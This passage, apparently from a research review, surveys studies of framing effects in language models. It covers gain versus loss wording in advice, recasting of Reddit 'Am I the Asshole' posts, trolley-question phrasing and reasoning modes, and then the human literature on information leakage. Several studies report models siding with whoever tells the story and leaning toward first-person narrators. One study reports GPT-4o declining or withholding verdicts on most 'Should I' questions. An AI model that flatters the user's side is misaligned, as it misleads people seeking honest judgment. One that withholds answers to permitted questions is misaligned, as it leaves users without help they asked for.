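The difference between the two kinds of model is still well supported, because it also appeared in a comparison that did not use this score. Across all conditions, the choices of the well-known reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the better average payoff, while the correlations for the conversational models were below 0.5. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical variant behaved like the reasoning models.

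### One probability stated in two ways

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios in which users asked for advice about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user was considering a doctor-recommended treatment for a chronic condition. In the gain version, the treatment had a 60 percent chance of leading to a positive health outcome, and in the loss version, it had a 40 percent chance of not leading to one.

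Each scenario appeared in gain, loss and neutral versions, with success probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the action's risk from 1 to 5. The main analysis covers the 6,644 groups in which a model gave valid answers to all three versions.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of groups. Of these changes, 98.1 percent were to or from "uncertain". The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in 0.63 percent of groups.

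| Model | Recommendation changed (%) | Changed between "yes" and "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6 | 0.1 |

When loss wording changed the advice, the new advice was usually more negative. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92 percent of the changes, so the framing effect is a *directional shift*, meaning that it moves verdicts the same way across many cases.

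A user could easily overlook such a shift, because the advice rarely reverses completely. The shift can still matter, because someone may drop a plan after hearing "no" but look for more information after hearing "uncertain".

The models also rated the risk higher under loss wording, by 0.29 points on average. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and 0.11 when it was 80 percent. Three people who rated a sample of the replies without knowing the wording also thought the action sounded riskier in the loss versions.

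To check whether chance could explain the changes, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question three times. The recommendation changed in 34.2 percent of comparisons between frames but in only 7.1 percent of comparisons between repeats of the same prompt, so the wording had an effect beyond chance.

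### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the same conversational scenarios. The more successful one was to state both probabilities, for example a 60 percent chance that the action would lead to a positive outcome and a 40 percent chance that it would not. This reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as the noise floor, and removed the average difference in risk ratings.

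This remedy turns the gain and loss versions into the same prompt, so only chance can make the answers differ. A result near the noise floor was therefore expected, and it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. They might still respond to which probability comes first, which the experiment didn't test because it always put the positive one first.

The remedy is still practical, because software could rewrite a user's question this way before passing it to a model. The model would then receive the same input from two users who described the same odds differently. This is close to the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman thought would protect people from framing effects. It makes advice more consistent but not necessarily better, since the standard wording could itself lead to poor advice.

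The other remedy kept the original wording and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome sounded positive or negative. Recommendations still changed in 22.8 percent of comparisons, so this was much less effective than removing the frame from the prompt.

### Why reasoning models were stable on gambles but not on advice

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before answering, yet their advice changed in about a third of groups. This seems to conflict with the stability that Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models. They tested GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5, but both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.

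A more likely explanation is that a model can calculate an answer to the gambles. An 80 percent chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, which is more than 3,500. In one of the advice scenarios, a user with $20,000 in savings is considering an $8,000 investment in a friend's startup. Beyond that, the prompt gives only the probability of a positive financial outcome, not how much the user could gain or lose, so no calculation can settle the question. The model has to judge whether the odds are good enough, and the wording can influence that judgment.

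Allowing the answer "uncertain" also creates more ways for wording to change the result. A model that leans slightly against a plan can say "uncertain" in one version and "no" in the other. Ge and colleagues allowed only two answers. Complete reversals were rare when "uncertain" was available, but the advice might not have been stable with only "yes" and "no", because models would have had to choose one even when uncertain.

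The style of the prompt may also matter. With the 32 conversational scenarios, the rate was 14.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 32.6 and 22.8 percent across all 240 scenarios. Some of this difference could come from the choice of scenarios rather than the prompt style.

If this explanation is right, stability on money gambles is weak evidence of stability in moral dilemmas, because few moral dilemmas have an answer that a model can calculate. Even the epidemic problem has no such answer, since both programs save 200 people on average. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test any reasoning models on their version of the problem.

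### Models may recognize the textbook problem

The epidemic problem appears in many textbooks and articles, which usually report how people answered. A model that prefers the sure program under "saved" and the gamble under "die" may be responding to the wording or reproducing a result from its training data, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these explanations using gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model designed to reason before answering. The model received either the textbook problem or an invented logistics failure with the same structure. The prompt either presented the problem as a routine task or named the psychological experiment. The table gives the share of choices of the sure option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

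| Version | Routine task | Prompt names the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented scenario | 2 | 79 |

The model almost always chose the sure option under both gain and loss wording when the prompt did not name the experiment, so the familiar text alone was not enough to produce the human pattern. Once the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option in the textbook problem 99 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent of the time under loss wording.

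Simple memorization also does not explain why the effect was larger in the invented scenario. The model may instead have learned that people in a framing experiment are supposed to change their choices, and so changed its own when the prompt named the experiment. Bose did not try naming a different experiment. Doing so would help show whether the model was responding to the name or to the scenario itself.

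Telling the model to be skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing was enough to reverse the effect. The gap went from 62 points to −32, meaning the model chose the sure option more often under loss wording.

These results come from one model and one scenario of each type, so they can't show that framing effects in other models are mainly imitation. The six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study had large gaps even though their prompts did not mention framing. But those prompts told each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", which may have been a weaker cue of the same kind. All four scenarios also kept the number 600 and the one-third split from the original problem. A test with new numbers in an ordinary conversation would be more informative.

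### Saving and harming in moral dilemmas

Most of these tasks are about risk, not morality. Ge and colleagues asked only about gains and losses of money. The users in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios mostly wanted advice about their own health, savings, careers or legal disputes. Three of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios concern money, equipment and forest. The outbreak is a moral problem because the choice determines how many other people live or die, but the prompt asks which option to choose, not which is morally right.

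Chandramouli and Gernand report the outbreak results separately for runs with information cards. The table combines the results for two, three and four cards, with 90 runs per wording.

| Model | Safe choices, "200 people are saved" (%) | Safe choices, "400 people will die" (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 44 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 66 | 33 |
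| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 81 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100 | 84 | 16 |

In four of the six models, the gap was larger for the outbreak than for any other topic. The difference was clearest in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, whose gaps on the other three topics were no more than about 3 points. GPT-4o mini was an exception, with a gap of 79 points for the reserve fund. Mentioning deaths may affect the models' answers more than mentioning other losses, or the outbreak may appear more often in the training data.

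None of these studies gave models the paired "Kill" and "Save" wordings that Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people, in which the outcomes are certain. Two other studies come closer to such moral dilemmas, but both vary more than the gain or loss wording.

Xu, Zhu and Yan's *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose one of three people. In two dilemmas, the model chose whom to help, for example by rescuing one person from the sea. In the other two, it chose whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a sinking hot-air balloon or hitting someone with a car whose brakes had failed. The people differed in features such as age, clothing or race.

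The models chose more consistently when deciding whom to help than when deciding whom to harm. In the harm decisions, they more often avoided naming a person, and their choices depended on the situation. They mostly chose to harm the 70-year-old and the person in luxury clothing in the balloon scenario, but the eight-year-old and the modestly dressed person in the car scenario.

This difference could be a position effect. Xu and colleagues list the ages as 8, 35 and 70, and the clothing as modest, stylish and luxury. The targets in the balloon story come last in these lists, and the targets in the car story come first. Xu and colleagues do not report varying the order in the prompts. If the order stayed the same, the models may have preferred different positions in the two stories rather than different victims.

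The stories also describe different outcomes, since rescuing one person leaves two behind while throwing one out saves two. A strict frame pair would keep the people and the outcome the same. For example, if a boat had room for two of three swimmers, one prompt could ask which two to rescue and the other which one to leave.

In the other study, Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on dilemmas, including 269 with an added phrase about the benefit of breaking a moral rule, such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Most models became more likely to favor breaking the rule. On average, such phrases affected the models more than vivid descriptions of suffering or a close relationship with the people affected. In a smaller survey of 132 people, they had the smallest effect of the three, at about 8 percentage points.

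The added phrase emphasizes the lives that breaking the rule would save, but not the harm it would cause. The shift therefore shows that a model can be influenced by emphasis on one side of a dilemma, which differs from describing both sides as gains or both as losses. Comparing "to save five lives" with "to prevent five deaths" in the same dilemma would test the gain-loss wording.

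## How the story is told and how the verdict is requested

Most tests of framing in language models use dilemmas of a few sentences. People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually tell a longer story about a quarrel, from their own side, and ask who was wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied how stable models' verdicts on such stories are in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users decide who was to blame.

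GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Each model gave its verdict first and then a paragraph of explanation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were trivial edits, such as changing the time of day or adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, one of them by retelling the story in the third person. The other six added persuasive content, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, although one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

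The table shows how often the rewrites changed the verdict, in percent.

| Model | Noise floor | Trivial edits | Viewpoint rewrites | Persuasive additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

### How much of this is noise

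Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the noise floor by giving each model the original posts three times and counting the posts on which the three verdicts were not all the same. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 percent of posts, so its noise floor is 3.9 percent. They calculated flip rates by comparing the verdict on each rewritten post with the most common of the three original verdicts.

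By this standard, only the viewpoint rewrites clearly had an effect. They changed verdicts at about three times the noise-floor rate, and their rate was well above the noise floor in every model. Trivial edits changed verdicts at a rate below the noise floor on average. Persuasive additions changed verdicts at a rate well above the noise floor in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not in the other two models.

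However, this noise floor is too high, because three answers have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the majority. If a model gives one verdict with probability p and another with probability q = 1 − p, the chance that three answers are not all the same is 3pq. The chance that a fourth answer differs from the majority of the first three is pq(1 + 4pq), which is between one-third and two-thirds as large. A noise floor of 8.3 percent therefore corresponds to chance flips in roughly 3 to 6 percent of posts. Trivial edits probably had a small real effect, most clearly in GPT-4.1, and persuasive additions probably had one in all four models.

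The rewrites mostly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. For 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 answers from each model and calculated the normalized entropy, a measure of how widely the answers were spread:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The entropy is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. Twelve answers for one verdict and three for another give an entropy of about 0.31. At an entropy of 0.05, the expected flip rate was 15 to 25 percent, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35 to 55 percent.

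Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and those that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. This ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the published flip rates for individual verdicts are too high to be consistent with the overall average of 12.4 percent.

### The viewpoint rewrites changed more than the viewpoint

Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts. The other viewpoint rewrite changed 21.3 percent, even though it kept the first person of the original posts. It mainly removed the forum's language, for example by changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

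The answer options changed too. For the original posts, models chose from the forum's abbreviations, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole." For the rewritten posts, they chose from labels about being at fault or in the wrong. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the flips may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

The 24.3 percent figure therefore measures the combined effect of viewpoint, vocabulary and answer labels. The gap of six percentage points between the two rewrites is a better but still rough estimate of how much the third person adds.

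Newer models show little overall shift in the narrator's favor. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from the same forum. In each post's thread, the top commenter had blamed the poster. Models replied in their own words to the original post and to a neutral version about "Person A." Another model then judged which reply put less blame on the poster. A score above 0.5 means the first-person version got the milder reply more often.

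GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so its first-person replies were milder more often than harsher, by 12 percentage points. These scores don't measure how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

In two smaller or less direct comparisons, models agreed more with a first-person speaker. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's interpretation of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that seven models deferred more to an opinion introduced with "I" than to one attributed to "they," by 13.6 percent on average.

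Telling the story from the opponent's side changes it more than telling it in a neutral third person. The small Gemma model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied often sided with whoever told the story. Giving the untrained model four example answers chosen to discourage flattery reduced how often it did this from 45 to 27 percent, while four random examples did not.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that models explained their verdicts more confidently after the viewpoint rewrites. They scored confidence as the number of confident words, such as "clearly," minus the number of hedges, such as "perhaps," per 100 words. The score rose by 0.082 in the third-person version and by 0.048 in the rewritten first-person version. Persuasive additions had smaller effects. Explanations became slightly more hedged when the narrator expressed guilt and slightly more confident when the narrator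 claimed to be right.

The change after viewpoint rewrites, 0.082, amounts to one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this substantial, but a reader would probably not notice it in a single paragraph.

### When self-defense backfires

One post came from a man whose girlfriend often had severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey tea, he asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind, which made her feel judged. He ended the post by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision.

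In the original version, three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault, and the fourth gave a verdict against the girlfriend. The rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Although this line was meant to help him, the three no-fault verdicts changed to verdicts against him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response called him "paternalistic," and Qwen2.5's called him "judgmental and unsupportive."

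This case is unusually dramatic. Across all posts, adding such a line increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points. But a model that simply agreed with the user would have ruled against the narrator less often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious.

The paper describes the two versions of the caffeine post as factually identical. The events are the same, but the edit removed the narrator's doubt and added a claim of innocence. If the question is whether he respects his girlfriend's choices, his attitude is part of the evidence, and a person might reasonably judge him more harshly when he shows no doubt.

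Other persuasive additions contain clearer evidence. "They've done this kind of thing before" reports further bad behavior by the other party, and "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" admits a pattern. The largest shift came from saying that other people blamed the narrator, which increased verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's opinions are weaker evidence than a new fact, but a judge could reasonably consider them. These shifts are therefore not framing effects in the strict sense. Changing the weather or the grammatical person comes closer to a pure framing change, although a listener may learn something even from the choice of viewpoint.

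Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, built this distinction into their experiment. They simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated the final advice of all four models on a scale from −1 (definitely do not act) to 1 (definitely act).

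An irrelevant remark about the weather did not change the average advice, but a new constraint relevant to the decision moved it by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas. In one example, a user who was considering exposing a resort's unethical practices added that they had no Wi-Fi and would leave in two hours. Even a stable model should adjust its advice to relevant facts like these.

The same models were less stable when only the structure of the conversation changed. Swapping the order of two arguments, one for acting and one against, reversed the advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases. Presenting both arguments in one message instead of two reversed it in 10 to 24 percent.

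Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not repeat identical conversations, so some of these flips may be noise. But chance can't easily explain why all four models gave more weight to the later argument when the arguments came in separate messages.

### Changing the request

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. In one version, the model explained its view before giving a verdict. In another, they moved the instructions to the system message, which developers use to tell a model how to behave before the user writes anything. In the third, they gave the model the story without asking it to judge. The table shows how often, in percent, each version produced a different verdict from the standard request on 100 unaltered posts.

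| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | No instruction to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

A larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts gave similar results. The requests that asked for a verdict produced matching verdicts 67.6 percent of the time. Only 35.7 percent of verdicts were the same under all three alternatives to the standard request.

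Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the verdict is requested matters more than any change to the story, but the two sets of flip rates come from different samples. To test changes to the request, they chose equal numbers of posts from four groups, sorted by GPT-4.1's first verdict. In half of these posts, GPT-4.1 had therefore blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the least stable. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, so the same changes to the request would probably cause fewer flips there.

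Moving the instructions also involved some rewording. The system-message version had shorter definitions of the verdicts, so its effect isn't due to position alone.

The most important difference for users appeared when the model was not told to judge. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent under the standard request to 9.2 percent, while 21 percent of replies contained no verdict. Models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The replies without a verdict can explain at most 21 percentage points of the 29-point fall.

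These figures depend on another language model, which sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. In a validation sample, it agreed with one human rater on only 48 percent of replies and with the other on 56 percent, while the two humans agreed with each other on 68 percent. It found no verdict in 40 percent of the sample, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the humans. Agreement was much higher on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is better supported than the 55 percent flip rate.

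*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found a similar gap between advice and judgment. When four smaller models gave advice on 11,565 posts, they mentioned warning signs about as often as the top human replies did, but were less likely to recommend a drastic step. In one case, the human reply told the poster to leave a partner, while the model asked if the poster had tried an open conversation.

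Instructions about tone can also change the substance of a reply. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more receptively with the user's perspective, its score for favoring the first-person version rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Having the model write its normal reply first and then revise the tone largely prevented this shift, giving a score of 0.48.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

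The wording of the question can matter just as much in a short dilemma. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about diverting a trolley to save more people. The model said "yes" 14 percent of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99 percent of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

Most of this difference came from replies that gave no clear answer. With the "Should I" wording, 69 percent of replies were refusals or discussions without a verdict, and only 17 percent were "no." A researcher who counted only the "yes" answers could mistake this caution for moral opposition to pulling the lever. The questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

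Himmelreich also found that a noise floor measured in a single session can miss changes over time. GPT-4o said "yes" to the original question 30 percent of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14 percent nine days later. The prompt and model version were identical, and answers were stable within each session. Researchers who test one wording on Monday and another the following week could mistake such drift for a framing effect.

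### Whether reasoning makes verdicts more stable

Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts when the form of the request changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B on the 1,200 posts and found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent, not far below the rates of about 22 to 28 percent between structured requests in the main test.

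The closest comparisons are between reasoning and standard versions of related models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured requests on 69.2 percent of posts with extended thinking and 67.8 percent without it. DeepSeek R1 did so on 61.3 percent of posts and DeepSeek V3 on 58.6 percent. The gap between o3-mini (78.4 percent) and GPT-4.1 (58.9 percent) was much larger, but those models differ in more than reasoning.

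When the models rechecked their reasoning under all three requests, their verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when they never rechecked it. Difficult posts probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) found much greater stability in newer models. It included ten pairs of short dilemmas, with the two in each pair differing only in wording. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. The table shows how many pairs received matching verdicts.

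| Model | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 |

Thinking mode did not improve consistency in any model, but consistency was already almost perfect without it. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a drop from 10 consistent pairs to 9 means little. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 in Qwen3.5.

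The paraphrase pairs were mostly easy cases, in which wording matters least, so these results don't contradict the instability on Reddit posts. In instant mode, the five models disagreed with one another on 2 of the 20 paraphrase prompts, compared with 5 of the 15 trolley problems in the same study.

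## Whether a frame gives the listener relevant information

People rarely choose at random between saying that a treatment has a 60 percent chance of working and that it has a 40 percent chance of failing. If they usually mention failure when they are worried about it, a listener who hears the second wording can reasonably suspect that the speaker is worried, even though the odds are the same. A language model whose advice changes with the wording might then be responding to evidence instead of making a mistake.

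The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *conversational implicature* for something a listener may reasonably infer from a remark beyond its literal meaning. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. This inference works because people expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs. A professor with anything good to say about the student's philosophy would have said it. The professor could add, without contradiction, that the student is a brilliant philosopher, which would cancel the implicature.

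Caamaño-Alegre (2021), in *On glasses half full or half empty*, applies this idea to framing. She argues that people normally use a description such as "half empty" in certain circumstances, and that listeners assume those circumstances hold unless the context rules them out. She points to experiments in which framing effects disappeared when the description included both frames, such as how full and how empty a glass was. This fits her account, because a speaker who gives both frames has not favored either, but it also fits prospect theory, because a reader who sees both has no single reference point to adopt.

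### What speakers reveal by their choice of words

McKenzie and Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to mention whatever exceeds a reference point, such as the earlier or usual amount. For example, they tend to call a glass at the halfway mark "half empty" if it was just full and "half full" if it was just empty. When a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions reveals something about the situation or the speaker, this is called *information leakage*.

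Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that a framing effect between logically equivalent frames is irrational only if the frames are also information equivalent.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe one of their experiments on how speakers choose a frame. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either five black sides and one white side or the reverse, and the researchers had secretly weighted it. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of participants reported the number of black results if black was the rarer color on the die, compared with 36 percent if it was the more common color.

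Another experiment tested listeners. Participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full, and their answers to a later questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

A frame can also reveal the speaker's attitude. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same number of successful projects in both versions. Participants more often described the brilliant team by its successes and the incompetent one by its failures. A positive description is therefore a kind of implicit recommendation. A manager who gives more money to a team described as having "30 successes out of 50" than to one described as having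 "20 failures out of 50" may be responding to that recommendation.

The argument that listeners should use such clues rests on Bayes' rule. Let C be a relevant condition, such as a treatment's death rate being higher than usual. If speakers are more likely to use the loss frame when C is true than when it is false, C is more probable after a loss frame than after a gain frame.

Suppose a patient has no idea whether a new operation is more or less deadly than the usual one, and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that doctors choose their words as the participants with the die did. They quote the death rate 83 percent of the time when it is higher than usual, and 36 percent of the time when it is lower. Otherwise they quote the survival rate. The patient should then reason as follows:

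P(worse than usual | "death rate") = (0.83 × 0.5) / (0.83 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.5) ≈ 0.70

P(worse than usual | "survival rate") = (0.17 × 0.5) / (0.17 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5) ≈ 0.21

A patient who hears about deaths has good reason to be more worried, even though the number is the same. If the doctor had tossed a coin to decide which rate to quote, both probabilities would stay at 0.5 and the patient should ignore the wording. A patient who already knows the usual death rate also learns nothing about it from the doctor's choice of words.

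*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Leong and others that tested whether these inferences cause framing effects. The study described a basketball player as having either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots." One group rated the player's value and gave higher ratings in the "made" version. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots and gave lower estimates in the "made" version.

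A third group read both figures for the player, so they saw no frame. They also read one estimate from the second group, and they rated the player more highly if that estimate came from someone who had read "made." An inference about typical players was therefore enough to produce the effect without the wording.

In a second experiment, the framing of the player had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical. The framing of a medical treatment affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

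### Why the epidemic problem is harder to explain

This account works well when a speaker describes one thing, such as a player or an operation. But in Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, the speaker describes both programs as gains or both as losses. A loss frame might suggest that the situation is bad, but that is not an obvious reason to choose the gamble over the sure program. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what a speaker would reveal by framing both options the same way.

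In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants read complete descriptions of both programs, chose one, and then described them to a committee. Among participants who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described the sure program's outcome in terms of people saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. By the calculation above, a committee that initially thought the speaker equally likely to prefer either program should put the chance that the speaker prefers the sure one at 63 percent after hearing "saved" and 27 percent after hearing "die."

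However, participants mostly described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, which the original problem doesn't do. The result therefore gives only indirect support for the idea that the original problem's wording reveals a preference.

Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, suggests instead that the two descriptions differ in literal content. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The sure program could then save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second, so it would make sense to like it less when the outcome is described as deaths.

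Mandel gave 147 people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked how they had understood the number. Sixty-four percent said "at least" and 30 percent said "exactly." He found a framing effect among those who read it as "at least" but not among those who read it as "exactly." Since participants reported their reading after choosing, some may have picked the one that justified their choice. Researchers also disagree about whether adding the word "exactly" removes the effect. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the "at least" reading explains framing effects in general, because people show similar effects with monetary gambles, where they are unlikely to read a sure gain or loss as only a minimum.

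### When more than one answer is reasonable

McKenzie and colleagues give another defense of framing effects that doesn't depend on what the wording reveals. Critics usually assume that a rational person has a complete ranking of the options, so that one is best or they are exactly tied. Unless the options are tied, which is rare, a person who chooses differently in two frames must choose a worse option in at least one of them.

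But people's values are often too imprecise for a complete ranking. Someone might think that an hour of a friend's pain matters between two and three times as much as an hour of their own. They should then accept an hour and a half of pain to spare the friend an hour, and refuse four hours. At two and a half hours, their values don't settle the question. This isn't an exact tie, because shortening their own pain by a few minutes would break a tie but still wouldn't settle the question here. If they accept under one description and refuse under another, neither choice goes against their values.

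Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues mention Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in such a conflict should look at the problem from several perspectives. Different frames can bring out different values, so a person whose response changes with the frame may be taking both values seriously. Bermúdez applies this argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to the epidemic problem.

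This defense is relevant to language models because wording mostly changes their verdicts in close cases, where both answers are often defensible. But the defense is limited, because two choices that are acceptable separately can be bad in combination. For example, Kahneman and Tversky constructed a pair of gambles in which people's typical choices together gave them a worse prospect than the opposite choices would have.

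A model also answers many people. If two patients have equally good claims to a kidney, giving it to either is defensible, but a model that always favored the patient listed first would be less fair than a coin toss, because it would systematically disadvantage patients listed second.

Kahneman and Tversky also claimed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't, but reported no data on this. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let a doctor's choice of wording, "80% cured" or "20% remain sick", influence her. Just over half thought that letting it do so was in her interest, whether or not they had read arguments for and against.

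In the epidemic problem, participants who switched programs between frames rated switching as mildly reasonable, with an average of 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who hadn't switched averaged 0.1. These figures cover only the 53 percent who passed a comprehension question, and McKenzie and colleagues note that other researchers got rather different results with another method. People's approval of their own answers is also weak evidence that the answers are rational.

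### Experiments that limit the account

If people respond to what a frame reveals about the speaker, they should respond less when the speaker had little choice of words. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. Reducing the speaker's apparent freedom to choose the frame only sometimes weakened the framing effect, mainly when the same participant saw both frames. Making the speaker a competitor instead of a collaborator weakened it consistently.

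The result for competitors supports the information leakage account, since it makes sense to distrust an implicit recommendation from someone who wants you to lose. The result for limited choice is harder to reconcile with it. Listeners may be used to treating wording as informative in ordinary conversation, and keep doing so when it no longer is. Part of the effect may also come from something simpler, such as the pleasant associations of "winning." In either case, responding to uninformative wording isn't justified just because wording is often informative.

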